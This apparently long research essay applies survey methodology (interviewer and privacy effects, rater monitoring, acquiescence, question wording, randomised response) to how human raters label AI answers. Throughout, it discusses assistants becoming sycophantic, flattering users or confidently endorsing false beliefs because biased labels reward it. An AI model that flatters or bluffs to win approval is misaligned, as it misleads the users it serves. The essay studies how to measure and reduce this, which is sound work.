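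Reeves and Nass advised product testers not to let the computer that demonstrates a product also ask for a rating of it. They recommended collecting the rating on paper or on a second computer, or showing people two products and asking how they differ, since someone making a comparison isn't thinking about the polite answer. Developers who ask raters to choose between two answers follow part of this advice, though Messick's condition that the options be equally desirable still applies.

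### An experiment on who asks

An experiment could settle whether courtesy makes flattery look better than it is. Each participant would ask an assistant to review a job application letter they had written. At random, half would get a frank review that names the letter's main weakness, and half would get a flattering one that leaves it out. Only after the conversation ended would the software randomly choose who asks for the rating, so that the choice could not affect the conversation:

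- the assistant, in its next message
- a plain form beneath the conversation, like a thumbs button but with the same scale as the others
- a separate website run by a university, which truthfully promises that neither the assistant nor its developer will receive individual ratings

All three would use the same question, "How useful was the help in this conversation?", and the same seven-point scale. Paying participants to answer would avoid the problem that only some users click. Afterwards, participants would say who they thought could see their rating, which would test Heyselaar's suspicion about connected machines.

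The main outcome is a difference between two differences:

courtesy's contribution = (flattering − frank, when the assistant asks) − (flattering − frank, on the separate website)

where each term is an average rating. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contribution of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each of the six groups needs

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 785 people

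or about 4,700 in total. The 4 is there because the outcome combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. Simply testing whether ratings are higher when the assistant asks would take about 393 people per group, but that would not show whether courtesy favours flattery. Petrasch and Jucks needed only 327 people to look for an effect of the same size, because every participant saw both of their conditions. That saving isn't available here, since people who had just rated a conversation in one place would remember their answer when asked again in another.

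If flattering reviews had a smaller lead on the separate website, developers would have good reason to stop assistants from asking for their own ratings. Results from the plain form would show whether thumbs buttons also need to change. If the lead were the same under every rating method, the 95% confidence interval for the change would extend only about 0.14 standard deviations either side of zero, and courtesy toward the assistant could explain little of the preference for flattering reviews.

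## A survey checked against university records: what privacy changes

Experiments on privacy usually compare people who answer an interviewer with people who answer a computer. If the second group admits to more, researchers assume the extra admissions are true. Couper, Singer and Tourangeau (2004), in *Does Voice Matter?*, acknowledged that recent studies of this kind had no records to test that assumption. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent graduates of the University of Maryland about their time as students and compared the answers with the university's records.

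The researchers randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. The table covers graduates whose records showed at least one D or F, the two lowest grades.

| Mode | Share who hid the D or F |
|---|---|
| Telephone interviewer | 32.5% |
| Automated telephone system | 27.8% |
| Web form | 20.0% |

The web form reduced the rate of false answers from 32.5% to 20%, a 38% drop, while the automated system reduced it by 4.7 points. Bad memory is unlikely to explain the difference, because random assignment should have spread forgetful graduates evenly across the modes. It may explain some of the false answers that remained on the web. Other graduates in that 20% may have come to believe their record was better than it was, and privacy wouldn't correct that either.

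The gap between the two private modes suggests that more matters than whether an interviewer hears the answer. People may trust a web page more than a telephone line to keep their answers private, or they may answer more carefully when they can read the question. *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, a 2026 review of 90 experiments, offers some support for the second explanation. It found that larger differences were more common when one group read the questions and the other heard them.

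Survey mode made little difference to what graduates said about the desirable parts of their record. Privacy seems to have reduced concealment but had little effect on boasting. It is hard to say which of these a preference label resembles, because a rater who prefers the flattering answer but marks the frank one as better is both hiding a taste for flattery and claiming a taste for frankness.

Kreuter and colleagues also found that graduates' own records influenced whether they considered a question sensitive. A labelling task could be harmless for most raters but awkward for the few whose honest choice would look bad. The effect of privacy would then look small when averaged over all raters.

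Suppose 60 of 100 raters privately prefer a frank answer to a flattering one but feel rude choosing it. If they hid that preference as often as graduates hid a bad grade from an interviewer, the flattering answer would get 59.5% of the votes. At the web form's rate, it would still get 52%. Privacy would therefore remove most of its lead in reward-model score, cutting it from 0.38 to 0.08, but honest labels would put it 0.41 behind. Nobody knows whether raters misreport at similar rates. Some graduates may have forgotten their grades, whereas raters are unlikely to forget a preference they formed a minute earlier.

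### Respondents who left before the end

Dropout in the Maryland study was far higher in the two private modes than with an interviewer. High dropout is common in automated telephone surveys. Couper and colleagues cite one that lost 24% of its respondents partway through, compared with 2% for human interviewers, and a review that found losses as high as 31%.

The graduates who finished the web survey may have been more candid to begin with than those who left early. University records can show whether people with poor grades were more likely to leave, but not whether the same was true of people who would have lied.

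It is possible to work out how lopsided the dropout would have to be to account for the whole difference between the web and the interviewer. If the mode had no effect on honesty, and nearly everyone finished the interview, then

(chance that a concealer finishes on the web) / (chance that a candid graduate does) = (20.0/80.0) / (32.5/67.5) ≈ 0.52

Dropout could account for all 12.5 points only if graduates inclined to hide a bad grade were about half as likely to finish the web survey as graduates inclined to admit one. That seems unlikely, especially for people who left before they reached any question about grades, but dropout could still account for some of the 12.5 points.

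### Satisfied customers on the telephone

A preference label is an opinion of a product, unlike a bad grade, which is a fact about the respondent. The nearest survey parallel is *Self-Administered Questions by Telephone* (Tourangeau, Steiger and Wilson, 2002), which found that customers of banks and fast-food restaurants reported less satisfaction to a private automated system than to a human interviewer. The interviewers hadn't provided the service, so these customers weren't sparing the feelings of anyone responsible for it.

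To test whether people simply give more extreme answers over the telephone, Ye, Fulton and Tourangeau (2011), in *More positive or more extreme?*, pooled 18 experiments that compared telephone interviews with another mode. Telephone respondents were significantly more likely to choose the most positive answers, such as the top satisfaction rating, but no more likely to choose the most negative ones. The pattern appeared to depend on the presence of an interviewer. Ye and colleagues suggest it may reflect a reluctance to pass on bad news, which some psychologists call the MUM effect.

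Dropout complicates these results too. Suppose 70% of customers would give the top rating, and 24% of all customers hang up on the automated system. In the extreme case where everyone who hung up was satisfied, the recorded share would fall to 46 out of 76, or about 61%, even though nobody had become more honest. Real dropout is surely less one-sided, but researchers still need to check who hung up before they attribute a modest difference in satisfaction to honesty.

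Privacy also changes the opinions people report on public questions. In *Comparing Oral Interviewing with Self-Administered Computerized Questionnaires*, Chang and Krosnick (2010) put 332 students one at a time in small soundproof rooms, where each student either typed answers into a computer or spoke to an interviewer over an intercom. Among white students, 49% told the interviewer that the government should give African Americans more help, compared with 36% on the computer. The share who wanted less help was 16% over the intercom and 38% on the computer.

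The 22-point difference is large, but privacy can't explain all of it. Students on the intercom had to hold the options in memory, and they tended to pick the last ones they heard. They also drew fewer distinctions when they rated eight political figures. Both are signs of less careful answering. There was no record of students' true opinions, but answers on the computer were more consistent with each other. For 29 of 38 measures, such as approval of President Clinton's work on crime, the computer answers were more closely related to students' ratings of the two 2000 presidential candidates.

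These experiments are most relevant to a developer whose staff sit with testers and ask what they think of a new assistant.

### What a screen has already changed

Paid raters also work on screens, so developers already have the improvement that Kreuter and colleagues measured when people answered on the web instead of to an interviewer. The remaining difference is between raters who feel watched at a computer and those who don't.

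Older research gives a rough idea of how much privacy matters. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 studies of how much people reveal about themselves. People revealed 0.62 standard deviations more on a computer than in a face-to-face interview, but only 0.20 more than on a paper form. The computer's overall advantage was 0.26 in studies where people sat alone and 0.15 in studies where others were present. The 0.11 difference is weak evidence because it compares different studies instead of randomly assigned people and was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

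The advantage of computers also shrank over the years. Weisband and Kiesler considered several possible reasons, including that people had become less in awe of computers and that electronic forms had come to look more like paper ones. Today's raters have used web forms all their working lives, so the larger early figures are a poor guide to their behavior.

A later meta-analysis was less favourable to computers. Richman and colleagues combined 673 effect sizes from 61 studies that ran from 1967 to 1997, and looked specifically at social desirability distortion. Overall, computers and paper differed by almost nothing. The average concealed some variation:

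- On questionnaires that measure socially desirable responding itself, people distorted their answers less on a computer, especially when they were alone and could go back to earlier answers.
- On other scales they distorted their answers more on a computer, but the difference was small when they were alone, anonymous and able to go back.
- Computerised interviews produced less distortion than face-to-face ones.

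So the screen itself doesn't make people candid. The conditions around it seem to matter more, although this evidence also comes from comparisons between studies. Early computer questionnaires often didn't let people go back and change an answer, and people who can't do so may choose a safer one. This suggests a simple change to labelling software: letting raters revise a choice before anyone sees it.

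A gain of 0.11 standard deviations could matter in preference data, though it is small and the 2026 review found that mode effects were typically below 0.2. If raters' private preferences were evenly split, and being watched moved their labels by 0.11 standard deviations toward one answer, the recorded split would be about 55.5 to 44.5. That corresponds to a lead of 0.22 in reward-model score, close to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature of an answer. Because this calculation applies a figure about private facts to opinions of chatbots, it shows only that an effect of this size would be worth looking for. Under Stocké's model, the shift could go either way, depending on which answer raters think will look better.

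### Who can see a label

A rater who works alone at home may still have several audiences:

- the developer that ordered the labels
- the vendor, which has to know who its raters are in order to pay them
- quality checkers, who reread a sample of the work
- software that times raters and compares them with one another
- for a chat user with a named account, the company that runs the assistant and can connect a thumbs-up to that account

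A promise of anonymity may keep some people from identifying a rater but not others. Zhang and colleagues asked Community Alignment's raters to leave personal details out of what they wrote, but the people running the project could still identify the raters.

Companies that train assistants rarely publish their rules for monitoring raters, but researchers who build datasets often describe theirs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess and pay preference raters, calls expert checking "the natural operational default". In *CapArena* (2025), where raters compared pairs of image captions, experts periodically reviewed each rater's work and gave feedback. The platform also discarded any judgement made in under five seconds and alerted the experts to watch anyone who was consistently faster than average more closely.

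Some projects correct raters individually. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of safety labels, project leads re-examined at least 15 of every 100 items, two or three times a week, and sent each rater the corrections with short explanations. Safety labels follow written rules, so leads can check them for errors. On questions of taste, the same routine would teach raters to match the lead's preferences.

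The penalties can be severe. *EmoBench-UA* (2025) had workers on the Toloka platform label emotions in Ukrainian text, after unpaid training and an exam. It permanently banned anyone who submitted three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each, and gave a one-day ban to anyone who skipped three in a row. *PhyGround* (2026), which collected ratings of AI-generated videos, removed 107 of its 459 raters, or 23.3%. It looked at four signals: whether a rater's scores hardly varied, whether they were the same on every dimension of a video, how long the rater spent on the page, and how far the scores were from other people's.

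Speed checks give nobody a reason to favour flattery or frankness. A check against other raters can. The measure in *PhyGround* is

deviation = average of |rater's score − another rater's score|

taken over everything that both people rated. Someone who thinks a video deserves a 2, and expects everyone else to give it a 4, can halve the expected deviation by writing 3. With a choice between two answers, a rater who expects 80% of colleagues to mark the frank one will match 80% of them by marking it and 20% by marking the other. *PhyGround* removed people only when several signals were abnormal together, so an honest dissenter was fairly safe there. But a rater who doesn't know the rule may not want to take the chance.

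Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that comparing raters also can't detect a bias they share. If most raters choose the flattering answer out of courtesy, the minority who answer candidly will look careless.

*How Humans Help LLMs* recognises that competent raters can honestly disagree, and proposes checking each rater's consistency with their own earlier judgements. This check removes the reason to guess what colleagues will say, but it doesn't make raters candid, because one who always marks what the developer seems to want will pass easily.

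### Privacy without careless labels

Developers monitor annotators because some click through tasks without reading them, and this would happen more often if the monitoring stopped. Careless errors do less harm than a bias that annotators share, but enough of them would make the labels poor value for money.

A vendor could keep most of the protection while hiding the labels from everyone who has power over the rater. Software could check speed and consistency, and the vendor could base pay on those checks. It could then delete the link to the rater's name before any person reads the labels. Experts could still review separate test items that have a correct answer. The arrangement would work only if raters trusted it, and a worker who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over quality scores might not.

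It is unknown whether this would change the labels. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to work either anonymously or under observation. The accounts of monitoring show that raters are watched, but they don't establish that raters adjust their choices to suit the people watching.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did run a labelling experiment, but on a different question. It secretly swapped raters' recorded choices and found that they did not detect the swap, a phenomenon psychologists call choice blindness. Reward models trained on the altered labels showed no visible change in standard quality measures. Some raters may have no firm preference to conceal, in which case anonymity would reveal nothing. Weakly held preferences may also be easy to sway, so even mild pressure from an auditor could matter.

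An experiment on how being observed affects raters would be much more informative if, like the Maryland study, it had something to check their answers against. No record exists of what raters privately prefer, but researchers could create a partial substitute. Some weeks before the labeling, raters could take an anonymous quiz on common misconceptions, with private codes linking each person's quiz to their later labels. They would then see a user state one of those misconceptions, followed by one answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it, and mark which answer is more accurate. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would know that a named reviewer would read their labels.

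A rater who got the fact right in the quiz and later marks the wrong answer as more accurate has misreported, made a slip or been persuaded that it is right. Slips and persuasion should be about equally common in both halves, so if these wrong markings were more frequent in one half, that would be evidence that observation changes what people report. The test works only for questions of fact. If a rater says a flattering review of a poem is the better one, no quiz can show whether the rater means it.

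## Agree-or-disagree questions and the wording of rating tasks

The wording of a question can change a rater's label even when the rater works in complete privacy. The clearest example is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Researchers measure it by randomly giving some people a statement and others its opposite. If the wording made no difference, the share of people who agree with the statement would match the share who disagree with its opposite.

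### A statement and its opposite

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment of this kind by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. When given the statement that "individuals are more to blame than social conditions" for crime, 59.6% of respondents agreed. When given the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed. Anyone who blamed both equally should have rejected both statements, which would have made the second figure larger. It was instead 16 points smaller, which suggests that at least 16% of respondents would have agreed with whichever statement they received.

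Another test replaces the statement with a choice. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compared two versions of a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Some respondents said whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". Others chose whether men are better suited, women are better suited, or both are equally suited.

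| Share who said men were better suited | 1974 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 47.0% | 37.7% |
| Choice of alternatives | 33.1% | 24.4% |

Acquiescence may not explain the whole difference, because only the second version of the question mentioned equality. But both versions showed a fall of about nine points in eight years, so either would have measured the trend correctly. Similarly, a developer who asks "Was this answer helpful?" about two versions of an assistant can compare them fairly even if both results are too high, as long as people are equally inclined to say yes to both.

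*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023, corrected in 2025) extended the test to 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. On all but one question, more people endorsed a claim when endorsing it meant saying yes. For example, 64% agreed with the statement that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with the statement that he had not. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem.

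Hill and Roberts correct for the bias by using both wordings and assuming that acquiescence, δ, is equally strong in each:

endorsement with the original wording = belief + δ

endorsement with the opposite wording = belief − δ

Averaging the two removes δ. For the FBI question, the corrected figure is (64 + 22)/2 = 43%, and δ is 21 points.

### Politeness, deference or low effort

In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) review three explanations for acquiescence. Some people may be polite by temperament and dislike friction. Some may assume the researcher believes the statement and defer to someone they think knows better. Others may be saving effort, since it is easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false.

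A replication suggests that low effort by respondents contributes a great deal to acquiescence bias, at least on cheap survey platforms. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of Hill and Roberts's work in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original platform and 3,036 on a panel known for better responses. With "not sure" counted as half an endorsement, endorsement differed between the two wordings by 11.7 points on the original platform and 4.9 points on the better panel. The panels also recruit different people, so effort may not explain all of the difference.

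The replication began with a coding error in Hill and Roberts's education data. Survey researchers had long found that less educated people acquiesce more. In Schuman and Scott's 1982 data, the choice version reduced the share favouring men by 22 points among people with less than 12 years of schooling, but by only 4 points among those with more than 12. Hill and Roberts had reported a similar pattern, but the survey company had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105. Once Cruz and colleagues removed them, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most. This result appeared again on the original platform but not on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents caused it. It persisted on the original platform even among people who passed every attention check.

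They found little support for one version of the deference explanation, in which well-informed people trust the researcher on details they can't recall. That leaves open whether paid raters defer to a company that decides if they get more work. The answer matters because saying yes to save effort requires a different remedy from saying yes because the developer seems to want it.

### Which labels acquiescence can affect

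The effect of acquiescence on a label depends on what "yes" means in the question.

| Question put to the rater | Effect of a habit of saying yes |
|---|---|
| "Was this answer helpful?" (yes or no) | Raises approval |
| "This answer is accurate" (agree to disagree) | Raises approval |
| "Does this answer contain an error?" (yes or no) | Lowers approval |
| "How accurate is this answer?" (not at all to completely) | No direct effect |
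| "Which answer is better?" (A or B) | No direct effect |

A rater's habit of saying yes is different from an assistant's habit of agreeing with its user. The rater's habit raises approval of frank and flattering answers alike. Suppose 40% of raters approve of a frank answer and 60% approve of a flattering one. If a tenth of those who disapproved of each answer start saying yes to everything, approval rises to 46% and 64%, and the flattering answer's lead shrinks from 20 points to 18. As with politeness, a uniform rise in approval does little harm to training. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* makes a related distinction for political surveys, where agree-or-disagree questions can inflate endorsement but their effect on how well a scale predicts other things is less clear.

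Acquiescence could still favour some answers over others. People say yes more often when they are unsure, so an answer full of claims raters can't check may gain more undeserved approval than a plain answer with a visible mistake. Training on these labels would encourage bluffing, whether or not it agreed with the user.

A developer could apply Hill and Roberts's correction by asking half the raters whether an answer is accurate and the other half whether it is inaccurate. But Saris and colleagues object that this balancing puts habitual yes-sayers near the middle of the scale, where they may not belong. Suppose 60 of 100 raters judge an answer accurate, 20 judge it inaccurate and 20 say yes to either question. The first wording would yield 80% approval and the second 60%. The average is 70%, although 75% of the raters who made a judgement thought the answer was accurate.

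Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this problem, but an answer's position on the screen can affect their choice. Kalton and Schuman report a slight tendency to pick the first option when people read the options themselves. When the options were read aloud, some studies found an advantage for the last one, while a set of four experiments found, if anything, an advantage of about 2 points for the first. If a flattering answer always came first and gained 2 points from its position, an even split would become 52 to 48, a lead of 0.08 in reward-model score. Randomly ordering the answers prevents position from systematically favouring flattery.

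### Asking for the judgement directly

Saris and colleagues recommend replacing agree-or-disagree questions with item-specific ones, whose answer options are the possible judgements. For example, a researcher would ask people whether their health is excellent, good, fair or bad, rather than whether they agree that it is excellent.

They tested this in the European Social Survey, with four experiments covering between 10 and 23 countries each. Respondents answered questions on the same topic twice, in different formats and about an hour apart. From the correlations between answers, the researchers estimated

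quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of variation in the answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than their habits in using that format. A quality of 0.5 means that opinions account for half the variation in the answers. The table gives figures for one question from each experiment, averaged across countries.

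| Question | Item-specific | Agree or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How often doctors discuss a treatment before choosing it | 0.74 | 0.37 ("usually"), 0.20 ("rarely") |
| How varied the respondent's work is | 0.80 | 0.64 (degrees of "true") |
| Whether to admit immigrants of other ethnic groups | 0.89 | 0.51 (5 points), 0.47 (7 points) |
| Whether immigration is good for the economy | 0.76 | 0.44 (5 points), 0.21 (11 points) |

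The item-specific versions were better in nearly every country, and the agreement versions were worse when their scales were longer. The low scores for statements with "rarely" are another reason not to rely on pairing statements with their opposites, because people make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative.

Acquiescence is only one possible cause. On an agreement scale, people also have to form a judgement and then work out how it maps onto "agree". A rater who disagrees that an answer was "generally accurate" may think it was wrong or that it was accurate throughout. The experiments don't separate this confusion from acquiescence, but item-specific questions avoid both.

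This correction should transfer well to ratings of a single answer, since it is inexpensive and doesn't depend on the subject of the survey. But it won't help raters who don't know the answer. Saris and colleagues asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients, which patients can hardly know. The quality of the item-specific version was only 0.21, while one of the agreement versions reached 0.48. A rater who can't judge whether a medical claim is true will face the same difficulty, however clearly the developer labels the scale.

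### The layout of a labelling task

The layout of a labeling task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five layouts for marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Each layout used the same 3,000 tweets, and three people judged each tweet in each layout.

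| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, selecting any that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Every tweet for offensive language, then every tweet again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

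People marked fewer tweets on the single screen than when they had to consider each category separately. Acquiescence may have contributed, since people tend to answer "yes" to separate questions, but people may also overlook a category when they can select another and move on. In both pairs of two-part layouts, people found less hate speech when they looked for it second. They may have been tired, or an offensive tweet may have seemed less hateful once they had already marked it as offensive.

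Kern and colleagues then trained language models on the labels from each layout. The model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language in a test set that combined all five layouts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of offensive and inoffensive tweets classified correctly) was 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The disadvantage was small, and four-fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts. The experiment also had no independent record of which tweets were hateful, so it shows that layout matters but not which layout is best.

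This result may not hold for preference labelling. If it does, a developer who gives raters a checklist of faults, including flattery, may record fewer faults than one who asks about each separately. If the developer changes the layout of the checklist between two rounds of labelling, an apparent fall in flattery may come from that change.

### Overall scores and confident answers

Most preference labels record a single overall judgement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how different errors affect that judgement. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 pieces of text, mostly by AI models, from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, such as a false statement, repetition or a refusal to answer a reasonable request. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals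 lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much less effect.

The crowdworkers may have cared little about factual errors or may have missed them. A second experiment suggests that they missed them, at least in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound either assertive or hesitant and had crowdworkers look for errors in the answers. The three researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers.

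The crowdworkers who missed errors seem to have made honest mistakes. Acquiescence, the tendency to answer "yes", can't explain the missed errors, because "yes" meant that an answer contained one. There is also no reason to think the crowdworkers were hiding what they saw. Such mistakes could favour sycophancy when an assistant confidently endorses a user's false belief.

The researchers' own checks were not blind expert judgements, and the models, including Llama 2 13B, were far weaker than today's. Better models probably make fewer errors that raters can spot quickly, which would make raters more likely to rely on confidence, but this experiment can't show that.

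### Changing what raters base their choice on

Some researchers have deliberately changed the wording of preference questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that every method of learning from preferences assumes a formula for how people choose. If people choose differently, the method will infer their preferences incorrectly. In three human studies, the researchers tried to bring people's choices closer to a given formula without changing what they valued.

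One study showed participants the quantities that the formula uses, which people normally can't see. Another trained participants to follow the formula, and the third changed the preference question. All three had significant effects.

This is the most direct evidence that a developer can change preference labels by rewording the question. But the aim was to make the labels agree with a formula, which is different from making raters more candid. Training raters to choose in a particular way could also teach them which answers the developer hopes to see. For sycophancy, the useful test would be whether rewording the question changes how often raters choose responses that agree with the user without good reason.

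A more familiar survey technique is the forgiving introduction, which presents an embarrassing answer as common or acceptable. A labelling task might begin, "Many people prefer a blunt answer to a kind one, and that is fine." This could help a rater who thinks the frank answer is better but worries about seeming harsh. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, suggest that forgiving wording may help when people are protecting their self-image, which they can do even when they know they are anonymous.

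The survey evidence is weak. *The impact of "forgiving" introductions on the reporting of sensitive behavior* (2011) describes an online experiment in which 3,802 people aged 12 to 89 answered questions about their use of sexual media. A forgiving introduction made no overall difference and increased reporting only among people aged 12 to 25 who tended to give socially desirable answers.

It is also unclear which choice the introduction to a preference-labelling task should excuse, because some raters may be embarrassed to choose the harsh answer and others to choose the flattering one. If it excused only bluntness, both groups would learn what the developer wants, and their labels could look less sycophantic without being more honest. Excusing both choices would be fairer, but it could make raters self-conscious about a decision that had not seemed sensitive. Bursztyn and colleagues warn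 that survey techniques for reducing desirability bias sometimes backfire in this way.

### Questions about other people

A third-person question asks what somebody else would do or think. According to the American Marketing Association's *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers*, such questions can reveal what people would not say about themselves, because people project their own behaviour and opinions onto others. The same guide reports that asking about respondents' social circles improved polling for the 2016 US presidential election. That improvement may not be due to projection, however, since people may know how their friends plan to vote.

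A developer could ask, "Which answer would most people prefer?" A rater who is embarrassed to like flattery might then choose the flattering answer as the one other people would prefer. As with anonymity, the label would then reflect the rater's own preference more accurately, but training on it would make the assistant more sycophantic. The question could also introduce errors, because a rater who dislikes flattery may wrongly believe that everyone else enjoys it.

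Asking raters "Which answer would help this person more?" has them judge what benefits the user instead of reporting what they like, so it might change the label given by someone who sincerely enjoys praise. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because participants credited the sycophantic chatbot with more emotional support but not with detectably better practical advice. If raters can distinguish those two benefits, asking about the relevant one should reduce the reward for empty validation.

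Raters may not always be able to tell agreement from helpfulness. Participants in the *Science* experiments thought sycophantic advice was better. HH-RLHF's raters also favoured agreement when choosing the more helpful answer, but they were imagining themselves as the user and might judge differently on someone else's behalf.

Asking raters about help could also overcorrect, because they may choose the stern answer for looking more responsible even when a grieving user has asked only for comfort. Instructions could define comfort as help when the user wants it, but raters would still have to infer from the conversation what the user wanted.

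### One quality at a time

Developers could instead ask raters separately which answer is more accurate, which is warmer and which is more useful. Item-specific questions did well in Saris and colleagues' experiments, and with separate ratings, an answer's warmth could not offset a mistake without the developer noticing. The developer would then decide how much each quality should count.

Suppose that raters judge the frank answer more accurate by 70 to 30 and the flattering answer warmer by 80 to 20. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these splits into leads of 0.85 for the frank answer on accuracy and 1.39 for the flattering answer on warmth. If accuracy is weighted 0.7 and warmth 0.3, the frank answer leads overall by 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.18. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.27. The developer can see and defend its choice of weights, whereas raters who give only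 a single overall rating each weigh accuracy against warmth privately.

But people's opinion of one quality can affect their judgement of another. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant did not make the statements in these answers any less true, but crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. A bad first impression seems to have influenced these judgements.

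Praise could have the opposite effect. Suppose 70 raters would have called the frank answer more accurate, but ten of them chose the flattering one because its praise impressed them. The split on accuracy would be 60 to 40, and the flattering answer would now lead by 0.13, even with the 0.7 weight on accuracy. To reduce this risk, a developer could remove the praise and ask one group to rate the accuracy of the factual claims alone, then have others judge the warmth of the full answer. This would work for a claim about vaccines but would be much harder for feedback on a poem, where the praise is the judgement that needs checking.

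## Hiding individual answers with chance: randomised response and preference labels

However well a developer words a question, somebody can still see each rater's answer. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a survey method that adds chance to every answer so that no single answer reveals what the respondent thinks or did. The researcher can still estimate how common an opinion or behaviour is in the group. Computer scientists have since applied the idea to preference labels, mainly to protect raters' privacy. Their experiments show roughly how large the drawbacks would be for a developer, but not whether the method would make raters more candid.

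### Warner's method

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each respondent uses a spinner that nobody else can see. With probability p it lands on "I have cheated on my taxes", and otherwise on "I have never cheated on my taxes". The respondent says only whether the statement is "true" or "false". A "true" may come from a cheat who got the first statement or from an honest taxpayer who got the second.

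If π is the share of people who have cheated, the share who say "true" is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

With p at 0.75, for example, 30% "true" answers imply that (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 10% have cheated. The estimate is correct on average, but less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question. With n respondents, its variance is

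λ(1 − λ)/(n(2p − 1)²) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first term on the right is the variance of a direct question, and the second is the variance the spinner adds. If the group splits evenly and p is 0.75, the terms are 0.25/n and 0.75/n. The total is four times that of a direct question, so the researcher needs four times as many answers for the same precision. The multiple is larger for rarer behaviour, at about nine if only 10% have cheated.

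With a higher p, the survey needs fewer answers for the same precision but protects each respondent less, because an answer of "true" multiplies the odds that the respondent has cheated by p/(1 − p).

| p | Odds multiplied by | Answers needed for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 times as many |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 25 times as many |

### List experiments and the crosswise model

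A list experiment hides individual answers without a spinner. The researcher shows a random half of respondents, for example, three harmless statements, and the other half the same three plus the sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, the sensitive statement is true of about 40% of respondents.

This method is imprecise. If the totals in each half have a standard deviation of about 1, measuring a 40% share takes about 17 times as many people as a direct question answered honestly would need for the same precision. A list experiment also doesn't label particular pairs of answers, so it can't be used to train a reward model. But a developer could use one to ask raters about their habits, with a sensitive statement such as "I have marked an answer as better because I thought the reviewers would prefer it".

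The crosswise model pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one that is true for a known share of people, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March". Respondents answer "same" if both statements are true or both are false, and "different" if only one is true. The main attraction is that neither answer sounds like a confession. The share who answer "same" follows Warner's equation, with p now the share of mothers born in those months.

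### Whether respondents become more honest

Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2005), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, combined six studies that could check individual answers against records. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods, so the technique reduced false answers but left most of them in place.

They also combined 32 studies that had no records and compared how much people admitted under each method. Such comparisons usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, showed that this assumption can fail. They used the crosswise model to ask about things that almost nobody in their sample could have experienced, such as receiving a donor organ. The estimates should have been close to zero, but the method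 produced many false positives.

Careless answers could produce this result. Someone who picks "same" or "different" at random says "same" half the time, which gives them an estimated 50% chance of having the trait. If 10% of respondents answer at random, a trait that nobody has will be estimated at 5% of all respondents. In preference data, random answers would move every split toward 50 to 50, which could make raters look less fond of flattery than they are.

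Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) used a better check in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. They asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure and compared the estimates with the official result. Direct questions understated the vote against the measure. List experiments came closer, and randomised response was among the most accurate methods. Comparing totals can't show whether individuals told the truth, because opposite errors may cancel out, but it does count false positives as errors.

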